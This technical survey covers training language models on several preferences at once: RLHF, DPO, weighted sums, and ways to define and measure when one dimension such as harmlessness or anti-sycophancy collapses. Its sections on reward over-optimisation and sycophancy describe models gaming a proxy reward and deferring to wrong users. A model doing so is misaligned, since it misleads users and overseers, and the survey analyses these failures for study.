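# Training language models on several preferences at once: weights, constraints, and the collapse of single dimensions

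## Background: how a model is trained on preferences

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every response that could follow it. Pretraining on large amounts of text sets these probabilities to match what people have written, and a second stage, supervised fine-tuning, shifts them towards example answers. Preference training adds information that both stages lack, about which of two plausible answers people would rather have. Developers show two responses to the same prompt to people, or to another model standing in for them, record the choice, and adjust the language model so that it produces the preferred kind more often.

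People may prefer a response because it is more helpful, less harmful, more truthful, or less flattering to a user who is wrong. Each of these qualities is a preference dimension, or an objective once training optimises it. The dimensions conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the most harmful one. A model trained on several dimensions can therefore gain on one and lose on another, and sometimes it ends up worse on a dimension than it was before training. The methods that try to prevent this all build on methods for training on a single preference, so this section describes those first.

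In an example small enough to calculate by hand, a user asks how to get into a locked phone, and only three responses are possible: A, full instructions; B, a cautious partial answer; and C, a refusal. Their helpfulness scores are 3, 1 and 0, respectively. The scores are invented, and a real model chooses among more responses than anyone could list, but the formulas are the same.

### From comparisons to a reward

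In practice nobody hands out such scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The usual procedure is to sample two responses from the fine-tuned model and have a labeller pick one. To get from choices back to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It posits a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and it makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

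$$\Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Labellers who judge the phone answers on helpfulness alone would choose A over B about 88% of the time (a reward gap of 2), A over C about 95% of the time (a gap of 3), and B over C about 73% of the time (a gap of 1). Some labellers choose the response with the lower reward, and the size of this minority is useful because it shows how far apart the two responses are. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to all three rewards would not change them.

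A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from such choices. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

### Reward minus a charge for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the language model for the highest possible reward. Taken literally, that is a bad idea. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted on, and the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on one top-scoring response. (A policy, here, is just the language model viewed as a distribution over responses.) So developers charge the model for moving away from the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which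 training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Beta sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. In the two-stage form relevant here, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting the reward model and then optimising this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

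The objective has an exact solution, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives a short route to it. Fix one prompt, write the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, and gather the logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

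The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Hence $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a third each. The best policy for helpfulness then depends on beta as follows.

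| Beta | A | B | C | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.302 | 0.247 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | about 2 in a billion | smaller still | 3.00 |

At a beta of 1, the optimal policy gets a reward of 2.65 and loses 0.57 to the drift penalty, for a net of 2.07. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 3 but loses $\ln 3$, about 1.10, for a net of only 1.90. The bottom row is also a realistic case, since Rafailov and colleagues tried betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one experiment. The optimal policy depends on the ratio of reward to beta, so halving beta has the same effect as doubling every reward, and a value of beta means little without the scale of the scores.

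### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is laborious. It needs a second network, and the language model has to generate fresh responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both by reading the closed form backwards. Solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

For a real model $Z(x)$ is a hopeless sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice through the policy alone. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

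$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of the trained and reference models' probabilities for a response. The margin $m$ is how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by beta. In the phone example, the reference model makes A and B equally likely. At a beta of 1, the best policy makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, the gap in helpfulness between them.

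Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical. Every log-ratio and every margin is therefore zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss on every pair is $-\ln\tfrac12=\ln 2\approx 0.693$. This holds for any dataset, dimension and beta, so 0.693 is a useful baseline. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.313, and a margin of −1 gives a loss of 1.313. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, an average loss below 0.693 guarantees that the average margin is positive, though the margin on some pairs may still be zero or negative.

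Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Leaving out $\beta$, the weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the model already orders well affect the update less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

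Their evidence for DPO comes from models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and partly from an automated judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. In that comparison, two people agreed with each other in 65% of cases, and GPT-4 agreed with people in 67% or 70%, depending on the wording of its instructions. This supports using GPT-4 as a judge, but the limited agreement between people suggests that the underlying preferences are not very firm. With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 also favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. DPO still spread quickly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) cites its use in larger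 projects such as Llama 3 and OLMo.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

The derivation suggests that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods reach the best possible policy if the comparisons are unlimited, the reward network can represent the true reward, and the language model can represent the optimal policy. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the language model is too limited to represent the optimal policy, and the reverse is true when the reward network is too limited to represent the true reward.

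*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes a limited language model worse than the one it started from. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits those and raises the probability of the first. At a beta of 2, the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. This happens even though the labels contain no errors, because of which pairs happened to be common in the data.

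Unlimited comparisons are the least realistic of the three conditions. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so we can't use the share of annotators who disagreed to estimate how strongly one response is preferred. Fisch and colleagues show that if, in addition, no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response's probability freely, the DPO loss has no finite optimum. It keeps falling as the margin between preferred and rejected responses grows to infinity, whatever the value of beta, though a larger beta can slow this growth. Some of the policies that minimise the loss even give almost no probability to the preferred responses, as long as the probabilities of the rejected ones fall faster. An explicit reward model can overfit too, but developers can regularise it separately, and once its rewards are finite, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves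 from the reference model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition, on the reference model. In the closed form, the optimal policy's log-odds for the preferred response equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by beta. If the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, a reward gap of 2 at a beta of 1 cuts the ratio only to about 13.5, so the RLHF optimum still favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum never favours the rejected response for any pair in the dataset. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1, they report that it does so for 45.5% of pairs.

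The phenomenon is real, but the conclusion looks too strong. According to an appendix to the same paper, the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. The proof that DPO and RLHF diverge relies on treating each pair's label as certain, so that a wider margin always lowers the loss. But that is true of every pair, including those that meet the proposed condition, and it is the same finite-data problem as before. If labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the best DPO margin equals the reward gap, and DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF, even where that policy favours the rejected response. The 45.5% figure also needs some care, because the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, against an average reward correction of 0.20. Differences in length probably account for a good part of that spread, since log-probabilities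 add up over every word of a response. The practical warning still holds, because a positive margin means only that the model favours the preferred response more than the reference model did, and the model may still favour the rejected one.

### Several dimensions at once

So far the phone answers have had only one score. Add a second, for harmlessness, and the example is complete.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reference probability |
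|---|---|---|---|
| A, full compliance | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, cautious partial answer | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C, refusal | 0 | 3 | 1/3 |

The reference model averages 1.33 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The best policy for helpfulness at a beta of 1 averages 2.65 on helpfulness and 0.24 on harmlessness. Its training objective left out harmlessness but did not penalize it.

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The outcomes that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, where no dimension can improve without another getting worse. As single responses, A, B and C are all on the front. But a model can mix responses, which changes the comparison when scores are averaged. A model that answers A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both dimensions, which beats B's 1 and 1, and also beats the reference model. A user might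 reasonably prefer B's consistent caution to an even chance of full instructions or a refusal, but average scores don't reflect that preference. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "Pareto front" for a set of models, each trained for a different balance of objectives, from which a developer or user can pick.

The Pareto front shows which outcomes are worth considering, but not which one to aim for. That choice still has to be made, and it can be made in the label, the reward or the loss.

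The oldest way to handle several preferences is to have labellers compare two responses, weigh everything that matters to them, and give one verdict. The training methods described above then apply unchanged, but the reasons for the verdict are lost. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out that a response may win because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or merely shorter, and that the comparison does not record which. They accept a single score where the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and can legitimately be traded against each other. In the phone example, if half the labellers judge on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, A beats C in exactly 50% of comparisons, although nearly every labeller has a firm view. A group that sees no difference between A and C would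 produce the same figure, so the Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish the two groups. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that the model "does not solve preference aggregation".

Combining preferences in the reward requires separate judgments for each dimension. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers on safety, has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Zhou and colleagues trained on 10,000 of its examples. Developers fit one reward model per dimension, combine the models' outputs into one number, and run RLHF on it. The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Because the dimensions are scored separately, developers can change the balance between them without collecting new labels.

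The last option is to combine the preferences in the loss. Each dimension keeps its own set of pairs and its own DPO loss, and training combines the losses with either fixed weights or multipliers that change during training. Some methods combine this approach with reward models. Zhou and colleagues' method trains with a DPO-style loss on one dimension and uses reward models for the others to correct the margin.

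Where the two dimensions are combined changes the result even when they count equally. Labellers who judge on helpfulness choose A over B 88% of the time, and those who judge on harmlessness do so 27% of the time, so 57% of the pooled labels favour A, which corresponds to a margin of 0.30. Two equally weighted DPO losses over the same pairs lead to the same margin, because each label enters the total as a separate term. Averaging the scores first gives A 1.5 and B 1, and under the Bradley-Terry model this gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference for A. The results differ because $\sigma$ flattens out at large gaps, so A's lead of 2 on helpfulness counts in full when the rewards are averaged but counts for less when only the choices are.

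## What it means for a dimension to collapse, and how it is measured

Training the model in the phone example for helpfulness alone, at a beta of 1, cut its average harmlessness from 1.33 to 0.24. Most people would readily call that a collapse. Smaller losses are harder to classify, because nearly every change to a model makes it worse at something, and whether a loss counts as a collapse depends on what the result is compared with.

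### Two definitions

The simplest comparison is with the model before training. On this relative definition, a dimension has collapsed if its score ends lower than it started while other dimensions improved. The alternative is to set a floor in advance and to count a dimension as collapsed if it ends below that floor, wherever it started. With $s_d$ for the score on dimension $d$ and $f_d$ for its floor, the two tests are

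$$\text{relative: } s_d^{\text{after}}<s_d^{\text{before}}\qquad\qquad\text{floor: } s_d^{\text{after}}<f_d.$$

With a floor of 1, the phone model has collapsed on harmlessness under both definitions. Real models can also meet one definition and not the other. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on four dimensions: anti-sycophancy (disagreeing with a user who is wrong), trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. Two language models graded the responses. The scores are log-odds, so zero means that an average judge has a 50% chance of passing a response on an average criterion.

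Supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's empathy score from 2.939 to 1.875, which is a collapse by the relative definition but not by the definition that uses a floor of zero. SafeRLHF, which optimises one objective under a constraint on another, raised the same model's trustworthiness score from −2.524 to −1.109, which is still below the floor. Wang and colleagues lean towards the floor definition, since their evidence of collapse in rival methods is that most of them leave at least one dimension with a severely negative score.

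The relative definition doesn't require deciding what is acceptable, but it allows a model that was already bad to stay bad, and read strictly, it counts any loss as a collapse, however small. A floor suits a safety requirement better, but it only works if its meaning on the scale is stable, which is a problem for the scale used in *Dual Optimal*.

Some losses are also acceptable trade-offs. Along the Pareto front, a loss on one dimension brings the largest possible gain on another. In the phone example, a model that gives full instructions 63% of the time and otherwise refuses averages 1.9 on helpfulness and 1.1 on harmlessness, and no other mixture of the three responses beats it on both. Its harmlessness is lower than the reference model's 1.33, which counts as a collapse under the relative definition, but it passes a floor of 1. A model on the front can still have a collapsed dimension.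 One that always gives full instructions is also on the front, with 3 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness. Somebody therefore still has to decide whether a loss is acceptable, even when it brings the largest possible gain.

### Problems with similar names or symptoms

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define reward over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher score from the reward model means a lower true reward. The best-known demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). There, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators, and a proxy reward model learned from its preferences. As optimisation against the proxy increased the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score first rose with the square root of that divergence and then fell. Over-optimisation can happen with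 a single objective, but with several it can collapse one dimension without the collapse showing in the score from that dimension's reward model.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. For example, if the preferred response drops from a probability of 0.5 to 0.3 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.05, the probability of all other responses rises from 0.1 to 0.65. At a beta of 1, the margin still rises from 0 to 1.57 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.189. This does no harm if the probability moves to equally good responses, but otherwise it can collapse a dimension. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%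 because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of preferred responses also falls on test data.

Loss of output diversity means that a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced this loss through Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from every training stage, by sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. On creative writing, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones and the fully trained models' to about 2.6, although an automated judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. In two branches of the family, supervised fine-tuning removed more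 of the diversity in meaning than preference training with DPO did, 62% against 4% in one branch and 38% against 23% in the other. Diversity is a property of a set of answers, so a judge cannot detect it by comparing two individual answers, and pairwise training on helpfulness or empathy gives no signal about it.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference collapse" narrowly, for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. If 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% another, a model trained for reward alone gives the majority's answer every time. A KL penalty makes this less extreme but adds the reference model's bias. If 70% of people prefer an answer that the reference model already makes 99 times as likely as the alternative, the best policy at a beta of 1 gives that answer 99.6% of the time, even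 though 30% of people prefer the alternative. Preference collapse therefore differs from dimension collapse, in which a quality of the responses suffers rather than a group of people. A model could improve on every quality, as the majority understands it, and still ignore the minority.

Model collapse, finally, concerns the training text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the degradation of generative models as developers train successive generations on more and more model-made data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) report in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate use of such data causes irreversible defects. *Position* (2025), a critical survey of how the term is used, finds eight definitions in 28 publications. It also argues that the most worrying predictions come from implausible set-ups. Many prominent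 papers assume that developers discard all earlier data at each round. Wang and colleagues use "model collapse" for something else, a loss of general ability after fine-tuning on narrow datasets.

### Tulu-2-7b before and after DPO

Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters: tulu-2-7b, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and tulu-2-dpo-7b, also trained with DPO. The last column of the table converts the log-odds into the chance that a response with the model's average score passes an average criterion.

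| Dimension | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.365 | 2.150 | +2.515 | 41% → 90% |
| Empathy | 0.969 | 1.765 | +0.796 | 72% → 85% |
| Anti-sycophancy | −1.927 | −2.770 | −0.843 | 13% → 6% |
| Creativity | 0.258 | −1.060 | −1.318 | 56% → 26% |

Anti-sycophancy and creativity both collapsed under the relative definition. Only creativity crossed zero, because anti-sycophancy was already well below zero before DPO. A developer who checked the final model against a floor of zero would find both problems but might wrongly blame DPO for all of the sycophancy, most of which was already there.

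The names of the dimensions are also broader than the criteria used to grade them. For creativity, the judges checked whether a response gave at least two actionable suggestions, organised its advice, and included a specific example or template. A model that merely started giving shorter, less structured advice would therefore lose the same points, although Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of "bold, original outputs". For trustworthiness, two of the three criteria are whether the response signals uncertainty and whether it suggests something to verify, so a model can raise its score considerably by hedging more often, whether or not its facts are better.

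One pair of models can show that such losses happen, but not how common they are or whether they come from DPO, the preference data or the training settings. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to training for helpfulness and harmlessness, but testing that would require training the same starting model on different preferences. They later trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, with a DPO loss averaged equally over the rejected responses for each dimension. Anti-sycophancy fell from −2.782 to −4.806 in Llama and rose from 1.935 to 15.200 in Qwen. If a change of model can reverse the direction of the effect, the Tulu figures are weak evidence of what DPO will do to anti-sycophancy elsewhere.

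### Win rates and reward-model scores

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. It is easy to understand and needs no numerical scale, but a single overall win rate is nearly useless for detecting collapse. Suppose labellers compare the phone model trained for helpfulness with the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers who judge on helpfulness choose the trained model's answer about 72% of the time, and those who judge on harmlessness choose it about 31%. A panel split evenly between the two chooses it about 52%, which looks like a slight improvement even though harmlessness has lost more than four fifths of its value.

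Separate win rates for each dimension would reveal the loss, but they saturate. If a judge always picks the better answer, a model that always loses narrowly gets the same 0% as one that always loses badly. Win rates also depend on the opponent. The 97% in creative writing was against a base model with no preference training, which is not hard to beat.

Reward-model scores show the size of a change, and developers can easily collect them for every dimension. But since only the differences between scores matter, zero is arbitrary, and a gain of 1 on one reward model may not equal a gain of 1 on another. Over-optimisation is a more serious problem, because the language model has learned to raise the score of the reward model used in training. A reward model kept out of training is a better check.

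How far to trust the score also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true preferences and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further drift brings no more attainable gain and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. On this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 12%. A dimension with few comparisons therefore needs a tighter limit on drift, and its reward model is a poor witness once the policy has moved far. The "true" preferences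 in this experiment are themselves a model's, however, so it measures how well small models imitate a large one.

### The worst dimension and hypervolume

Averaging the scores across dimensions can hide a fall in one of them. Tulu's four scores average −0.27 before DPO and 0.02 after it, a gain of 0.29. Wang and colleagues report two averages, a "dignity" score for anti-sycophancy and trustworthiness and a "peer" score for empathy and creativity. Tulu's dignity score still rises by 0.84 even though anti-sycophancy falls by the same amount, because trustworthiness gains three times as much.

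The worst-dimension score replaces the average with a minimum, so no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss. It comes in two versions, to match the two definitions of collapse:

$$\min_d\,\big(s_d^{\text{after}}-s_d^{\text{before}}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_d\,\big(s_d^{\text{after}}-f_d\big).$$

For Tulu, creativity falls the most (−1.318), while anti-sycophancy has the lowest score against a floor of zero (−2.770). The two measures identify different dimensions, so a report of "the worst dimension" should state which measure it uses. A minimum also reflects only one dimension and is sensitive to noise in that dimension.

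Hypervolume combines all the dimensions into one measure. It is the volume between an outcome and a chosen corner point that is worse than any acceptable outcome. (The corner is usually called the reference point, which is unrelated to the reference model.) With two dimensions and a corner at (0, 0), the volume is the area of a rectangle. In the phone example, the reference model scores 1.33 on both dimensions, for an area of 1.78. The model trained for helpfulness scores 2.65 and 0.24, for an area of 0.64. Because the scores are multiplied, a score near the corner on one dimension lowers the whole measure.

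The result depends heavily on where the corner is placed. With the corner at (−10, −10), the reference model's area is 128.4 and the collapsed model's is 129.5, so the collapsed model now scores higher. Putting the corner at the floors avoids this, because any outcome below a floor then adds no area.

Researchers mostly use hypervolume to compare sets of models, where adding collapsed models can raise the score. A set's hypervolume is the area that at least one of its models covers. A model that splits its answers evenly between full instructions and refusals scores 1.5 on both dimensions and covers 2.25. Adding the model trained only for helpfulness and one with the reverse scores, trained only for harmlessness, raises the total to 2.80, though each has collapsed on one dimension. The higher total makes sense if users will choose from the whole set, because a wider range is worth having,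 but it is misleading if the developer will release only one model.

### The Many-Facet Rasch Model

All of these measures take the scores as given, but grades from a judge mix the quality of a response with the strictness of the judge. The Many-Facet Rasch Model, a tool from psychometrics, tries to separate them. Wang and colleagues fit one such model per dimension to yes-or-no grades:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})}=\theta_{mq}-\gamma_j-\delta_r-\phi_q.$$

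Here $\theta_{mq}$ is the quality of model $m$'s response to question $q$, $\gamma_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_r$ is the difficulty of rubric criterion $r$, and $\phi_q$ is the difficulty of the question. If the response quality is 2, the judge's severity is 0.5, the criterion's difficulty is 1 and the question's difficulty is 0.5, the log-odds of passing are 0 and the response passes half the time. A lenient judge, with a severity of −0.5, would pass the same response 73% of the time. Fitting the statistical model estimates the qualities from the grades, and a model's score on the dimension is its average $\theta_{mq}$ over all questions.

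Two judges grade each response on three criteria per dimension, giving six grades. If all six are passes, $\theta_{mq}$ has no finite best estimate, for the same reason that the DPO margin has no finite best value on a pair with only one label. Wang and colleagues add a penalty on large values, which keeps the estimates finite but also partly determines their size. GPT-4.1 passed about 78% of the criteria for the two dignity dimensions, and its calibrated dignity score is 10.48. Taken literally, that score means the odds of passing an average criterion are about 36,000 to one.

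The calibration also changes some rankings. Mistral-Large passed 71% of the dignity criteria and Qwen-2.5-72B passed 67%, but Qwen has the higher calibrated score, 8.04 to 6.10. Judge severity cannot explain the reversal, since both models faced the same judges, criteria and questions. It probably happens because the calibration converts each response's grades to log-odds before averaging, which gives the most weight to responses that pass or fail everything. Wang and colleagues present the wider spread of the calibrated scores as a greater ability to tell models apart, but stretching the scale would also widen the spread without adding information.

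### Whether the dimensions share a scale

An average or a minimum across dimensions makes sense only if a point on one dimension is comparable to a point on another. Wang and colleagues claim that it is, because the same models answer the same questions, the same two judges grade every response on all four dimensions, and the judge severities and question difficulties average to zero within each fit. They compare this to common-person equating in educational testing, which uses the results of people who took two exams to put both exams on one scale.

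The argument doesn't account for the criteria, which differ between dimensions. Each fit also sets the average difficulty of its own three criteria to zero, so a score of zero on empathy means even odds of passing an average empathy criterion and isn't comparable to a zero on anti-sycophancy. One anti-sycophancy criterion requires the response to correct a mistake or pose a sceptical question, which looks considerably harder than using respectful, non-judgmental wording, as one empathy criterion requires. If Wang and colleagues had chosen empathy criteria that were 2 points harder, every model's empathy score would have dropped by about 2, and Tulu's 1.765 after DPO would have become roughly −0.2 without any change in the model.

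It does not help much either that the same models took all four tests. Common-person equating works when both exams measure the same ability. If the same students take a mathematics exam and a swimming test, their results do not show how many points in mathematics equal a length of the pool. One extra point multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7 on every dimension, but what counts as passing differs between dimensions.

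The zero point also depends on who the judges are. As a check, Wang and colleagues added Gemini as a third judge, and its severity on anti-sycophancy was +2.47. The three severities must average to zero, so the average for the two original judges moves from 0 to about −1.24. Every model's anti-sycophancy score also drops by about 1.24, again with no change in any response. Wang and colleagues had estimated that the effect of a third judge would be at most 0.125, assuming its severity would not exceed 0.5.

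The order of the responses barely changed, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.90 and 0.96. Comparisons within one dimension are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between dimensions or with zero. The Tulu changes are reasonably reliable, since adding a constant to both scores does not change the difference between them. The claims that creativity fell below zero and that it fell further than anti-sycophancy are weaker.

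Agreement among three language models does not show that people would agree with them. The calibration model subtracts each judge's general severity, $\gamma_j$, but this term is the same for every response, so it cannot correct for a judge's preference for long answers or a particular model's style. Human reviewers checked the training examples in *Dual Optimal*, but the calibrated scores come only from the automated judges.

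Tulu's standard errors run from 0.013 to 0.078, and the fall in creativity is more than 30 times its standard error. These errors cover only how precisely the grades determine the scores of two fixed models, and exclude variation between training runs, which can differ in data order and other random choices. Measuring that variation would require several DPO runs from the same starting model, and the comparison has only one.

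## Weighted sums of objectives

The most direct way to train on several rewards is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to one, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is also called linear scalarisation. The weighted sum is itself a reward, so RLHF runs on it unchanged, and the closed form for the best policy still holds with the sum in place of $r$. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) usually means RLHF on such a sum.

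In the phone example, helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$. The combined score is $3w$ for A (full instructions), 1 for B (the cautious partial answer) at any weight, and $3(1-w)$ for C (refusal). At a beta of 0.1, the best policies are as follows.

| Helpfulness weight | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 99.7% | 0.01 | 2.99 |
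| 0.50 | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.51 | 64.4% | 0.3% | 35.3% | 1.93 | 1.06 |
| 0.52 | 76.6% | 0.3% | 23.1% | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 95.1% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 99.7% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2.99 | 0.01 |

Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly eliminates refusals because the closed form contains an exponential. The odds of A against C are $e^{3(2w-1)/\beta}$, so at this beta each 0.01 increase in the weight multiplies them by about 1.8. Harmlessness meets a floor of 1 at a weight of 0.51 but not at 0.52. Both dimensions stay at or above the reference model's 1.33 only if the weight is between about 0.496 and 0.504.

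A larger beta makes the outcome less sensitive to the weights. At a beta of 1, a weight of 0.6 gives A 50%, B 22% and C 27%, and harmlessness averages 1.05. But training also achieves less, since equal weights then raise both averages only from 1.33 to 1.38.

B's combined score is always 1, while the better of A and C always scores at least 1.5, so the best policy gives B less than its original probability of one third at every weight and every beta. With equal weights, the best policy therefore gives full instructions or a refusal, each about half the time, which is probably not what a developer who chose those weights intended. But this depends on the scores. If B scored 2 on both dimensions, it would be the best single response for any helpfulness weight between one third and two thirds, and at equal weights and a beta of 0.1 the best policy would choose it 98.7% of the time.

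### Which outcomes weights can reach

Without the drift penalty, if every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. The guarantee is weaker when a weight is zero, because the objective ignores that dimension even where it could be improved without making any other dimension worse.

The converse, that every point on the front is best for some choice of weights, also requires the set of attainable average scores to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set is convex if the model can use any distribution over responses, because a policy that follows one distribution 30% of the time and another 70% of the time has average scores 70% of the way from the first distribution's scores to the second's. At each point on the front of a convex set,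 some straight line touches the set without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

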